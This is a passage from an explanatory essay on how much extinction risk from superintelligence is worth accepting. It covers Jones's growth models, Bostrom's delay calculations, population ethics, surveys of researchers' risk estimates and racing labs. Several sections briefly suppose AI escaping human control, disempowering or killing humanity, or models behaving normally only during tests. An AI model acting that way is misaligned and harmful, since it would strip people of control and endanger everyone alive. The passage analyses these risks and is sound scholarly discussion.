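*The Economics of p(doom)* calculates how much extinction risk a planner would accept if AI raised growth but not life expectancy. With growth of 30 per cent a year and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner would accept a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction when γ is 1, but only 0.28 per cent when γ is 1.5 and about one in 90,000 when γ is 2. (The paper's text gives the figure for 1.5 as 0.0028 per cent, but its table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent.) Most studies of individuals put γ above 1, according to the paper.

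These limits are so low mainly because the model values life very highly. Its results imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption when γ is 1.5, and about 47,000 when γ is 2. Few people would spend anything like that to protect themselves. If we instead use Jones's figure of six years of consumption, the limit for γ = 1.5 rises from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. Greater risk aversion reduces the acceptable risk, but it brings the risk close to zero only if life is also worth vastly more than people's behaviour suggests.

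Jones expects poor people to be more willing to accept the risk, because extra consumption benefits them more. With logarithmic utility, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American values a year of life at 3.7 times their annual consumption. If the AI carried a 2 per cent annual extinction risk, which the average American should refuse, this person would want it to run for 13 years, with a total extinction risk of 23 per cent. That assumes the growth reaches the poor, which it might not.

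The model fails at very low incomes, however. When γ is 2, the formula gives a negative value to any life with consumption below about $5,700 a year, a seventh of the US average. This absurdly implies that people this poor would be better off dead. Jones calibrated the model for Americans, so these break-even risks should not be applied to the whole world.

The people making the decision may be unusually willing to gamble. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, quotes Jones's warning that AI entrepreneurs "may not have the average person's risk tolerance". *The Economics of p(doom)* makes the same point about political leaders and the heads of frontier labs. If γ is close to 1 for them and 2 for everyone else, they could sincerely judge a 30 per cent risk worthwhile, while most people would accept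 at most a 5 per cent risk for the same growth.

### Can caring about the future justify more risk?

Jones finds that a planner who cares more about future people should accept less risk of extinction if AI brings only wealth. He lowers the discount rate from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent, which is negative because the number of births is growing. The break-even risk for infinite consumption then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when γ is 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 per cent when γ is 3.

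But if AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises to about 91 per cent in both cases. Without AI, adding the 1 per cent death rate to −0.45 per cent gives a combined discount rate of 0.55 per cent. With AI, the death rate falls to 0.5 per cent and the combined rate to 0.05 per cent. The future is then worth about 11 times as much, so the break-even risk is 1 − 1/11, or about 91 per cent.

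This result depends on choosing a discount rate that almost exactly cancels the lower death rate. It also assumes that the birth rate stays the same when people live longer, so the population grows faster forever. The planner counts the welfare of the extra people as a benefit of AI.

Jones argues that permanent population growth isn't essential, and gives an example without it. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, the population eventually doubles and then stays constant. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent, which is still very high but well below 91 per cent. If limited resources kept the population at its present size, longer lives would mean fewer births. The total number of years lived would not increase, so longer lives would give this planner no reason to accept any risk.

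*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post, supposes that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year and compares ways of valuing the additional people. The acceptable risk is 52 per cent if welfare rises in proportion to population, 36 per cent if each doubling of the population adds the same amount of welfare, and 8 per cent if the value of each additional person declines even faster. The choice of how to value additional people can matter as much as the choice of γ.

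Jones's models, like Bostrom's, all treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction the same way as the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two differently, and that their view could justify stricter limits. This assumption matters most for the results about cures, which weigh ordinary deaths directly against extinction.

### What if people can make the AI safer first?

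In the basic models, the only way to avoid the risk is to give up AI. Jones recognises that it may be better to delay AI until further work can't make it any safer, and then apply his calculations to the remaining risk.

Houlden tests a six-month pause that reduces the annual extinction risk from 1 per cent to either 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. He assumes that running the AI would produce growth of 30 per cent a year. The pause raises welfare only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. At best, the pause increases the value of the future by 3.3 per cent. When it reduces that value, the loss is about 0.4 per cent.

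When the planner can choose the length of the pause, a longer one may be worthwhile. If the annual risk falls by about 10 per cent for each year of waiting, a 5-year pause reduces it from 1 to 0.6 per cent and a 13-year pause to 0.27 per cent. Houlden originally found that few planners should pause at all. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code, which had selected the best of the nearby options instead of the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is right in more cases. This is plausible because a planner with a high γ gains little from extra wealth and so loses little by waiting for it.

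### How much should society spend on reducing the risk?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's US economic output (GDP) per head. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people.

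In his baseline, the risk of extinction in about ten years' time is 1 per cent. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, or 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is 0.5 per cent. Giving some weight to future generations raises the 15.8 per cent to 29.5 per cent.

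Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, in all of which people placed no value on future generations. The best level of spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In 33 per cent of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

These results are hard to reconcile with the $10 million value Jones places on a life. With GDP at about $85,000 a head, the baseline policy costs about $134,000 per person over the decade. It reduces the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent, which is worth only about $33,000 per person. The model appears to measure spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life as a multiple of one year's income, which would make safety look about ten times as valuable as it should. If the units matched, the baseline would justify no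 spending. Spending a full year's GDP would cost each person $85,000 and remove only a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $25,000.

The $100,000 figure is unaffected, and it could still justify a lot of spending if safety work is effective. Spending $1,000 per person would be an excellent bargain if it removed that same quarter of a point. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested at least 1 per cent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. He could well be right, but that depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

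### What do newer models add?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, starts from this gap in the evidence. Gan supposes that a regulator wants to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe to about 1 per cent without delaying any advance in AI by more than a year, and defines a catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control. The numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to pace AI development. They include a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed for 18 months.

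Gan's solution is to put all of a lab's computing power into safety research first, and then carry out the development it would have done anyway. The lab's computing power quadruples each year, so after a year's delay that development needs only an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Much of the rest can keep supporting safety research.

The regulator can meet both the limit and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Meeting the limit requires researchers to halve the danger almost six times, and at the inferred productivity each halving takes at least 2.9 months. At the lowest productivity for which Gan's plan works, the plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years.

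Gan does not weigh the lost services against the remaining risk, so the model can't show whether 8 per cent is acceptable. If the whole 8 per cent were a risk of extinction, Jones's planner with γ = 2 would reject it if AI brought only faster growth. If AI also halved the death rate, 8 per cent would be well below the highest risk the planner would accept.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that stopping technological progress is not necessarily safe, because it leaves people exposed to any dangerous technology that already exists. Faster growth may bring protective technology sooner, and it makes people richer and so more willing to pay for safety, just as v rises with consumption in Jones's model. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. This is an argument for technological progress in general,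 and it supports a particular AI system only if that system removes more danger than it adds.

The planners in all these models choose for society as a whole, but companies compete. Jones described the race to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab has a reason to continue even though all of them would be better off slowing down. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In the model, once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though building AGI has a negative expected value. A company might therefore accept a calculation like Jones's, see that the risk is above its own limit, and build the AI anyway.

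## How does the answer change when future generations count?

Human extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent anyone else from being born. Bostrom's 2026 models include only the deaths. On an impersonal view, future generations count too, so the loss (L in the break-even formula) also includes all the happiness, discoveries and art they would have produced.

### Why is killing everyone so much worse than killing almost everyone?

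In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, but he believes the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

If only deaths count, most people are right to see a bigger difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and one that kills everyone. Out of today's eight billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill another 80 million. But the 80 million survivors of the first war could have descendants. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. Rendall, of the University of Nottingham, quotes an estimate that killing everyone would be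 about a million times worse. That fits Bostrom's figure of 10,000 trillion people who might yet live on Earth, which is 1.25 million times today's population.

Parfit points out that people can agree with him without being utilitarians. Utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. Others care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would regret that the greatest achievements never happened.

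His comparison assumes that the survivors recover. Alexandrie and Eden accept his ethics but question this assumption, according to a summary of their chapter, *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective*. If the first war left the population permanently half as large, it would also destroy about half of the future, and the two wars would be much closer to equally bad.

The same reasoning applies to AI disasters with survivors. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord counts three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. A superintelligence that spared some people but never let them regain control could therefore be almost as bad as one that killed everyone. In Bostrom's 2026 model, by contrast, the chance that some people survive makes the gamble more attractive.

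### What does a delay cost?

A larger future also makes delay look expensive. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the energy that stars give off while nobody uses it. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support this many simulated people at once:

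10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If each simulated person lived for a century, every second of delay in colonizing space would mean roughly 10²⁹ fewer lives. Bostrom also gives a cautious estimate that leaves out simulated people and assumes ten billion biological humans around each star. Even then, each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

Bostrom argues that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically change when settlement begins only by years or decades. A delay of that length would lose a tiny share of the value of settling space, while extinction would lose all of it. He concludes that removing one percentage point of existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

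A short calculation shows where a figure like this comes from. Suppose that the future lasts T years, all equally good, and that humanity's chance of surviving the launch of superintelligence is s. Launching now has an expected value of s × T. Waiting d years raises the chance of survival by Δ but shortens the future, so its value is (s + Δ) × (T − d). Waiting is better if:

d < T × Δ / (s + Δ)

If T is a billion years and Δ is 0.01, then T × Δ is 10 million years. Since s + Δ cannot be more than 1, the longest worthwhile delay is at least that long. If s is 0.8, it is about 12 million years.

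If future generations count, a one-year delay is justified if it raises the chance of survival by only about one in a billion. If only deaths among people now living count, the delay must reduce the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points, which is eight million times as much. Almost any delay that makes AI safer meets the lower threshold, but a delay that does nothing for safety still fails.

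In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by considering the expansion of the universe. Whole galaxies move beyond humanity's reach every year, but they are only about one part in five billion of what it could reach, too little to justify a "grand strategy of haste". At that rate, lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of up to 50 million years.

The impersonal view justifies a low limit on risk only while people can delay superintelligence, and it doesn't support giving it up for good. If only superintelligence could take people beyond the Earth, 10,000 trillion (10¹⁶) more people might live without it, compared with about 10³⁰ over a billion years with it, even on Bostrom's cautious estimate. If the choice were then between launching now and never launching, B would be so much larger than L that the break-even risk would be almost 100 per cent.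 Jones's planner, who barely discounts the future and accepts a 91 per cent risk, also has to choose between AI now and no AI.

### Has Bostrom changed his mind?

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom also asks what follows if only existing people count. If none of them will live to see space settlement, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. He considers this a very important problem, comparable to world poverty and disease, but not one that outweighs everything else.

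However, he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance that some people alive today live long enough to benefit below 1 per cent, since a cure for ageing might arrive in time. They could gain enormously, but only if the technology arrives while they are still alive. A utilitarian who counts everyone, including future generations, should always choose safety over speed. Speed matters more on the person-affecting view, but the risk of dying of old age still has to be balanced against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

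The 2026 paper quantifies that balance, so it is not a sign that Bostrom has abandoned his earlier argument. In a footnote, he repeats that very long delays can be best from an impersonal perspective if they reduce existential risk. He also does not claim that the person-affecting view is correct. On the forum, he defended studying it partly because governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live.

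His choice shows which question he wanted to answer first. It also limits his conclusion that high risks are "often worth accepting", so a reader who cares about future generations can't simply adopt it.

### Do other dangers make waiting unsafe?

If humanity waits for safer AI, it might die out in a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that superintelligence might have prevented. Ord calls such dangers state risks, because people face them for as long as a dangerous situation lasts. Launching superintelligence is a transition risk, which people face while moving from one situation to another. Fitch, who interviewed Ord, said that state risks need the fastest possible response and transition risks need sustainable management.

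Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the two against each other. The next table applies its rule to an AI risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, assuming that a successful launch ends the other dangers. The first row gives Bostrom's 2026 result for comparison.

| What counts | Yearly risk from other dangers | Launch once the AI risk is below | Best wait |
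|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespans of people now living | None | 19% | 8 months |
| Humanity's whole future | 0.18% | 1.7% | 23 years |
| Humanity's whole future | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Humanity's whole future (a billion years) | None | 1 in 100 million | 160 years |

The yearly risk of 0.18 per cent comes from Ord's estimate, reported in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. That estimate includes the risk from AI, so the risk from other dangers must be lower than 0.18 per cent a year, and the best wait must be longer than 23 years.

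Other dangers reduce the wait from more than a century to a few decades, but they don't justify launching at once. They would do so only if they carried a risk of about 2.6 per cent a year, or a 93 per cent chance of destruction within a century. They matter more if safety research is slow. If the AI risk fell by only 1 per cent a year, the 0.18 per cent annual risk from other dangers would raise the threshold for launching to about 15 per cent. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and warned that selfish actors would accept more.

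### Could a pause become permanent?

A permanent ban could waste most of the future too. Bostrom explains how one might come about without anyone intending it. A government could postpone a launch each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water for another minute. The people in charge might also always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, because others would replace them before they grew old. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he is more concerned about a world with one dominant power or a single international authority.

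Suppose a temporary pause would reduce the extinction risk from 20 to 10 per cent but might become permanent. If a permanent pause would waste all of humanity's potential, the temporary pause is worth trying only if its chance of becoming permanent is below one in nine. If people could still achieve half of that potential without superintelligence, the limit rises to one in four.

This is a better argument for haste than the harm from delay, because the possible loss is similar in size to extinction. But a "permanent" ban would have to last hundreds of millions of years for the loss to be that large. A thousand-year ban would take up only a millionth of a billion-year future. It is hard to see how people could enforce a ban for much longer than that, unless the enforcement system became a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

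How good the future is matters, as well as whether humanity survives. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the idea that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless, and recommends also trying to improve the values, institutions and distribution of power that may become permanent this century. In the calculation above, making a surviving future 1 per cent better is worth a delay of about 10 million years. This could favour waiting if people used the time to build better institutions, or haste if a delay allowed a dictatorship to take the lead.

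### Is anyone wronged by never existing?

If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, it is natural to think they have wronged nobody. *The Worseness of Nonexistence* describes an idea that many people find attractive and that would explain why: one outcome can be worse for a person than another only if that person exists in both. If so, extinction is not worse for the people who would otherwise have been born, because they never exist. In the comments on Bostrom's paper, one reader compared this view to a sociopath's. Another replied that altruists can sincerely hold it, since it isn't obvious that they should create happy people while others suffer.

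The view has trouble with choices that affect the distant future. In one of Parfit's examples, a society adopts a risky energy policy that causes a catastrophe much later. The policy also changes whom people meet and when they have children, so eventually nobody alive would have existed without it. If the victims' lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them, yet it still seems wrong. Parfit calls this the Non-Identity Problem and argues that we need a principle about the lives people live, whoever they turn out to be.

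Adding up everyone's welfare leads to a different problem. It implies that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that avoided both problems but admitted he had not found one.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues that people may not have a duty to protect the far future, even if doing so would have the best results. Mogensen rejects the principle that people must do whatever is best once the stakes are high enough, and argues that the Non-Identity Problem gives further reason to doubt such a duty, at least for the kinds of improvement that longtermists usually discuss.

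These arguments could remove future people from L, but the deaths of eight billion living people would remain, and objecting to those deaths requires no theory about unborn people. The strict person-affecting view also has a consequence that few of its supporters may want. If everyone became infertile but otherwise lived a long and happy life, then on that view the end of humanity would be bad only if it made those lives worse. Anyone who thinks it would be bad for another reason already gives some weight to the future.

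### Could AI successors make up for the loss?

The 10³⁸ people who Bostrom estimates could live at once would all be minds running on computers. If such minds count, they may not need to be human. In 2003 he defined existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI. Someone who cares only about total welfare might find little to regret if AI killed everyone and then filled the galaxies with happy minds. Häggström calls people who favour replacing humanity in this way "AI successionists".

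Let w be the probability that AI successors would have a future as valuable as humanity's. Extinction would then destroy, on average, a share 1 − w of the future's value. If w is 50 per cent, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth at least 5 million years of delay instead of 10 million. If w is 90 per cent, it is still worth at least a million years. It would be worth less than a year only if w were above 99.99999 per cent.

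Nobody has grounds for that much confidence. We do not know whether AI systems can have experiences, and one that escaped human control might use the galaxies for something other than happiness. People who stayed in control could also create happy AI minds themselves. Reserving one star for humanity would use only a ten-trillionth of the stars in the supercluster. Human extinction would be an improvement only if AI minds would do much better without us, perhaps because people would mistreat them or refuse to create them. Waiting would give people time to learn how to treat AI minds well.

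This argument also can't be added to Bostrom's 2026 case for an early launch. AI minds that do not yet exist don't count on a person-affecting view. They do count on an impersonal view, but on that view a delay of a few years loses almost no value.

### What should someone do who is unsure between the two views?

One method is to work out how good an option is on each view, multiply each result by the probability that the view is right, and add them up. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this method increasingly favours the option that is best on the total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. This happens even if the person using the method thinks the total view is probably wrong.

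Suppose that a ten-year delay would reduce the extinction risk by one percentage point, and that someone gives the impersonal view only a 1 per cent chance of being right. On the simple count for people now living, the delay allows 620 million ordinary deaths and prevents 80 million expected deaths from AI, a net loss of 540 million lives. On the impersonal view, with 10,000 trillion future people at stake, it gains 100 trillion lives. The average is:

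0.01 × 100 trillion − 0.99 × 540 million ≈ 1 trillion lives gained

The gain is almost 1,900 times the loss. The delay would be the worse choice only if the person thought the impersonal view had less than about a 1 in 185,000 chance of being right.

The view with the larger stakes dominates because the method gives a life the same value under both views, even though they differ on which lives count. If the stakes are the supercluster's 10³⁰ lives instead of the Earth's 10,000 trillion, a probability of one in a billion billion that future generations count would be enough to decide the answer, so estimating how plausible each view is hardly affects the result. Häggström was already uneasy about this kind of reasoning in 2016, long before Bostrom made a case for haste. He worried that policymakers would take literally Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage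 point is worth at least 100 million lives.

Another method puts both views on the same scale, so that the best available option scores 1 on each view and the worst scores 0. The table compares three waiting times for an AI risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. It uses Bostrom's basic 2026 model and ignores other dangers.

| Wait | Life expectancy of people now living | Chance that humanity survives the launch | Person-affecting score | Impersonal score |
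|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1,120 years | 81% | 1 | 0 |
| 11 years | About 1,000 years | 94% | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 160 years | 65 years | Almost 100% | 0 | 1 |

Someone who thinks the two views equally likely would give the 11-year wait an average score of 0.78 and each of the other two options 0.5. The 11-year wait scores best for anyone who puts the probability of the impersonal view between about 14 and 73 per cent. These exact limits mean little, because the scores depend on which options are on the list. But the 11-year wait does well because it removes two-thirds of the risk and gives up about a tenth of the expected years of life, which is true however the options are scored.

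A person who is unsure whether future generations count should look for delays that make AI much safer while doing only modest harm to people alive today.

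## Are the probabilities and the expected-value rule reliable enough for this decision?

Every calculation so far has taken a probability of extinction as given, and most have then applied the rule of choosing the option with the higher expected value. A precise break-even risk is not much use if the probability is a guess, or if that rule leads to bad decisions when humanity's survival is at stake.

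### How far apart are the estimates?

Researchers get these probabilities mostly by asking people. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that random groups answered different versions of the question. The broadest was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another was about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and another set a limit of 100 years. An earlier version of the paper (2024) gives the averages for each question.

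A year earlier, 169 specialists and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts, argued about them for several months and could earn money by persuading one another. Few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

In May and June 2026, the same institute asked a panel of experts about a smaller catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of people within five years. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, distinguishes between a future of slow AI progress and one in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

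| Who answered | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, with no time limit, because people can't control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
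| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% | – |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% | – |

These differences are large enough to reverse a decision. Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in return for faster growth alone. The superforecasters' median is far below that limit, the researchers' median is almost equal to it, and the researchers' mean is more than three times the limit.

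The choice between the median and the mean matters too. Suppose nine experts put the risk at 1 per cent and one puts it at 91 per cent. The median is 1 per cent, but someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the mean:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%

News reports usually give the median, which doesn't reflect how alarmed the most worried people are. The mean does, but a few careless answers of 50 or 100 per cent can raise it a lot.

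### What do the surveys measure?

The researchers' answers are partly inconsistent. Those asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI gave a median probability of 10 per cent, while those asked about the same outcomes from AI in general gave 5 per cent. The first probability can't be higher than the second, because losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcomes easier to imagine.

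The answer format can matter even more. In another survey, people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods replies that researchers who meant a tiny risk would probably have entered 0 or 1 per cent, rather than 5. This is reasonable, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on AI researchers.

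AI Impacts also acknowledges that its question combines extinction with disempowerment, and suspects that many respondents were thinking of disempowerment. If extinction made up only a fifth of the researchers' 16.2 per cent, someone who counts only deaths would be weighing a risk of about 3 per cent.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey because he thought many questions were written from the viewpoint of an "AI-doomer". If others who shared his view also declined, the survey's risk estimates would be too high. But the invitation did not mention risk, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very capable AI also gave a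 median estimate of 5 per cent, so a high turnout among people already worried about AI can't explain that figure.

Another doubt is whether those respondents knew enough to answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Learning more might change their estimates, though researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

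Self-selection has a much stronger effect at public events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, using almost the same question the 1,321 researchers answered. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent. People who attend a talk about extinction are presumably more worried about it than most people are.

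Adding AI models' estimates to the human ones would mostly count the same opinions twice, because the models learned from texts that include the surveys of researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the same question as the researchers. The models' median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the researchers. In 18 per cent of their explanations, the models referred to polls, experts or forecasters.

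### Can anyone check the forecasts?

We can test a weather forecaster by checking whether it rained on about a tenth of the days with a 10 per cent forecast of rain. Estimates of the risk of human extinction cannot be tested this way, because extinction can happen only once and nobody would be left to record the result.

Even if humanity survived, we would learn little about which forecasts of extinction risk were right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 10 per cent and another at 0.38 per cent, and we trust them equally. Survival would lower the chance that the first forecaster was right only from 50 to about 47 per cent, because both thought survival was likely.

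The tournament's organisers looked for indirect evidence in the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025, on subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. If the people with the best short-term forecasts had also agreed about extinction, that would have been a reason to trust them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

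Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

This counts modestly against the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk. Experts surveyed in 2026 thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress, so forecasters who expected slow progress in 2022 may have set the risk too low. But forecasters who misjudged the speed of AI could still be right about its dangers. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, which suggests that general pessimism explains part of the disagreement.

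### What if the argument behind an estimate is wrong?

An estimate may come from a calculation instead of a survey, but the calculation could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report on a physics experiment might give a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

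Those assumptions are generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

The same problem would affect a lab that calculated a very low risk for a new AI system. Suppose its argument puts the risk at 0.01 per cent, but has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 10 per cent. The total is:

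0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.51%

That is about 50 times what the lab calculated. With a second, independent argument of the same quality, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.25 per cent, and the total risk would fall to about 0.035 per cent. But two safety arguments are not independent if both rely on the model behaving normally during tests.

Ord and colleagues say that this correction hardly changes an estimate as high as 10 per cent. That is true if the argument is almost certainly sound, but arguments about superintelligence are much less certain. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the reasoning behind a 10 per cent estimate is worthless, the overall probability could be anywhere from 7 to 37 per cent, depending on how likely extinction is if the reasoning fails. The possibility of error also lowers very high estimates, so someone whose argument makes extinction 99 per cent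 likely should be less than 99 per cent confident of it.

### Who judges the risk, and who acts first?

The people who judge the risk often have something to gain from taking it. Suppose everyone would lose 100 units of wellbeing from extinction, and an ordinary person would gain 10 from successful AI. That person would break even at an extinction risk of 10/110, or about 9 per cent. A founder who would gain another 15 from wealth and fame would break even at 25/125, or 20 per cent. If they agree that the risk is 15 per cent, the founder will want to go ahead and the ordinary person will not, even though neither has made a mistake.

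Money and status can also distort the estimate itself, because people find it easier to believe what suits them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. NASA, which had a launch schedule to keep, dismissed their concerns.

However, self-interest doesn't seem to make everyone at AI companies give low numbers. Amodei and Hubinger have both given estimates above the median researcher's 5 per cent, though not for exactly the same event. Self-interest may instead bias beliefs that surveys rarely cover, such as how great the benefits will be or how much worse a rival would handle the danger.

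Even if nobody is selfish, a group can take too many risks when any member can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the value of a project and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one of them mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people does so is:

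1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that the project's true value is −1, and that each lab's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single lab has a 16 per cent chance of going ahead by mistake. The chance that at least one lab does so is 29 per cent with two labs, 50 per cent with four and 82 per cent with ten. The most optimistic lab effectively decides whether the project goes ahead, and its estimate is probably too high.

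One remedy is for each lab to require a higher estimate of an action's value before it acts. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, each of four people should go ahead only if their estimate is above 1, instead of above zero. In the case just described, this would cut the chance of a mistake from 50 to about 9 per cent. The labs could also share their evidence and decide together.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction, and at first planned to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb and told a colleague, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project.

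The model probably exaggerates the problem for frontier labs, because the labs read the same research and may make the same mistakes. If all four labs always made the same error, the chance of a wrong decision would stay at 16 per cent. But people who thought building superintelligence was a terrible idea were unlikely to found a company to do it, so the labs' leaders may be more optimistic than a random group of experts.

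The same reasoning applies to anyone who can block a good project. If a treaty to slow AI needs every country's agreement, a single government that wrongly thinks the treaty is harmful can stop it.

### The double-or-nothing bet

Better estimates would not remove doubts about the expected-value rule. In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen described an imaginary bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. Cowen asked whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing.

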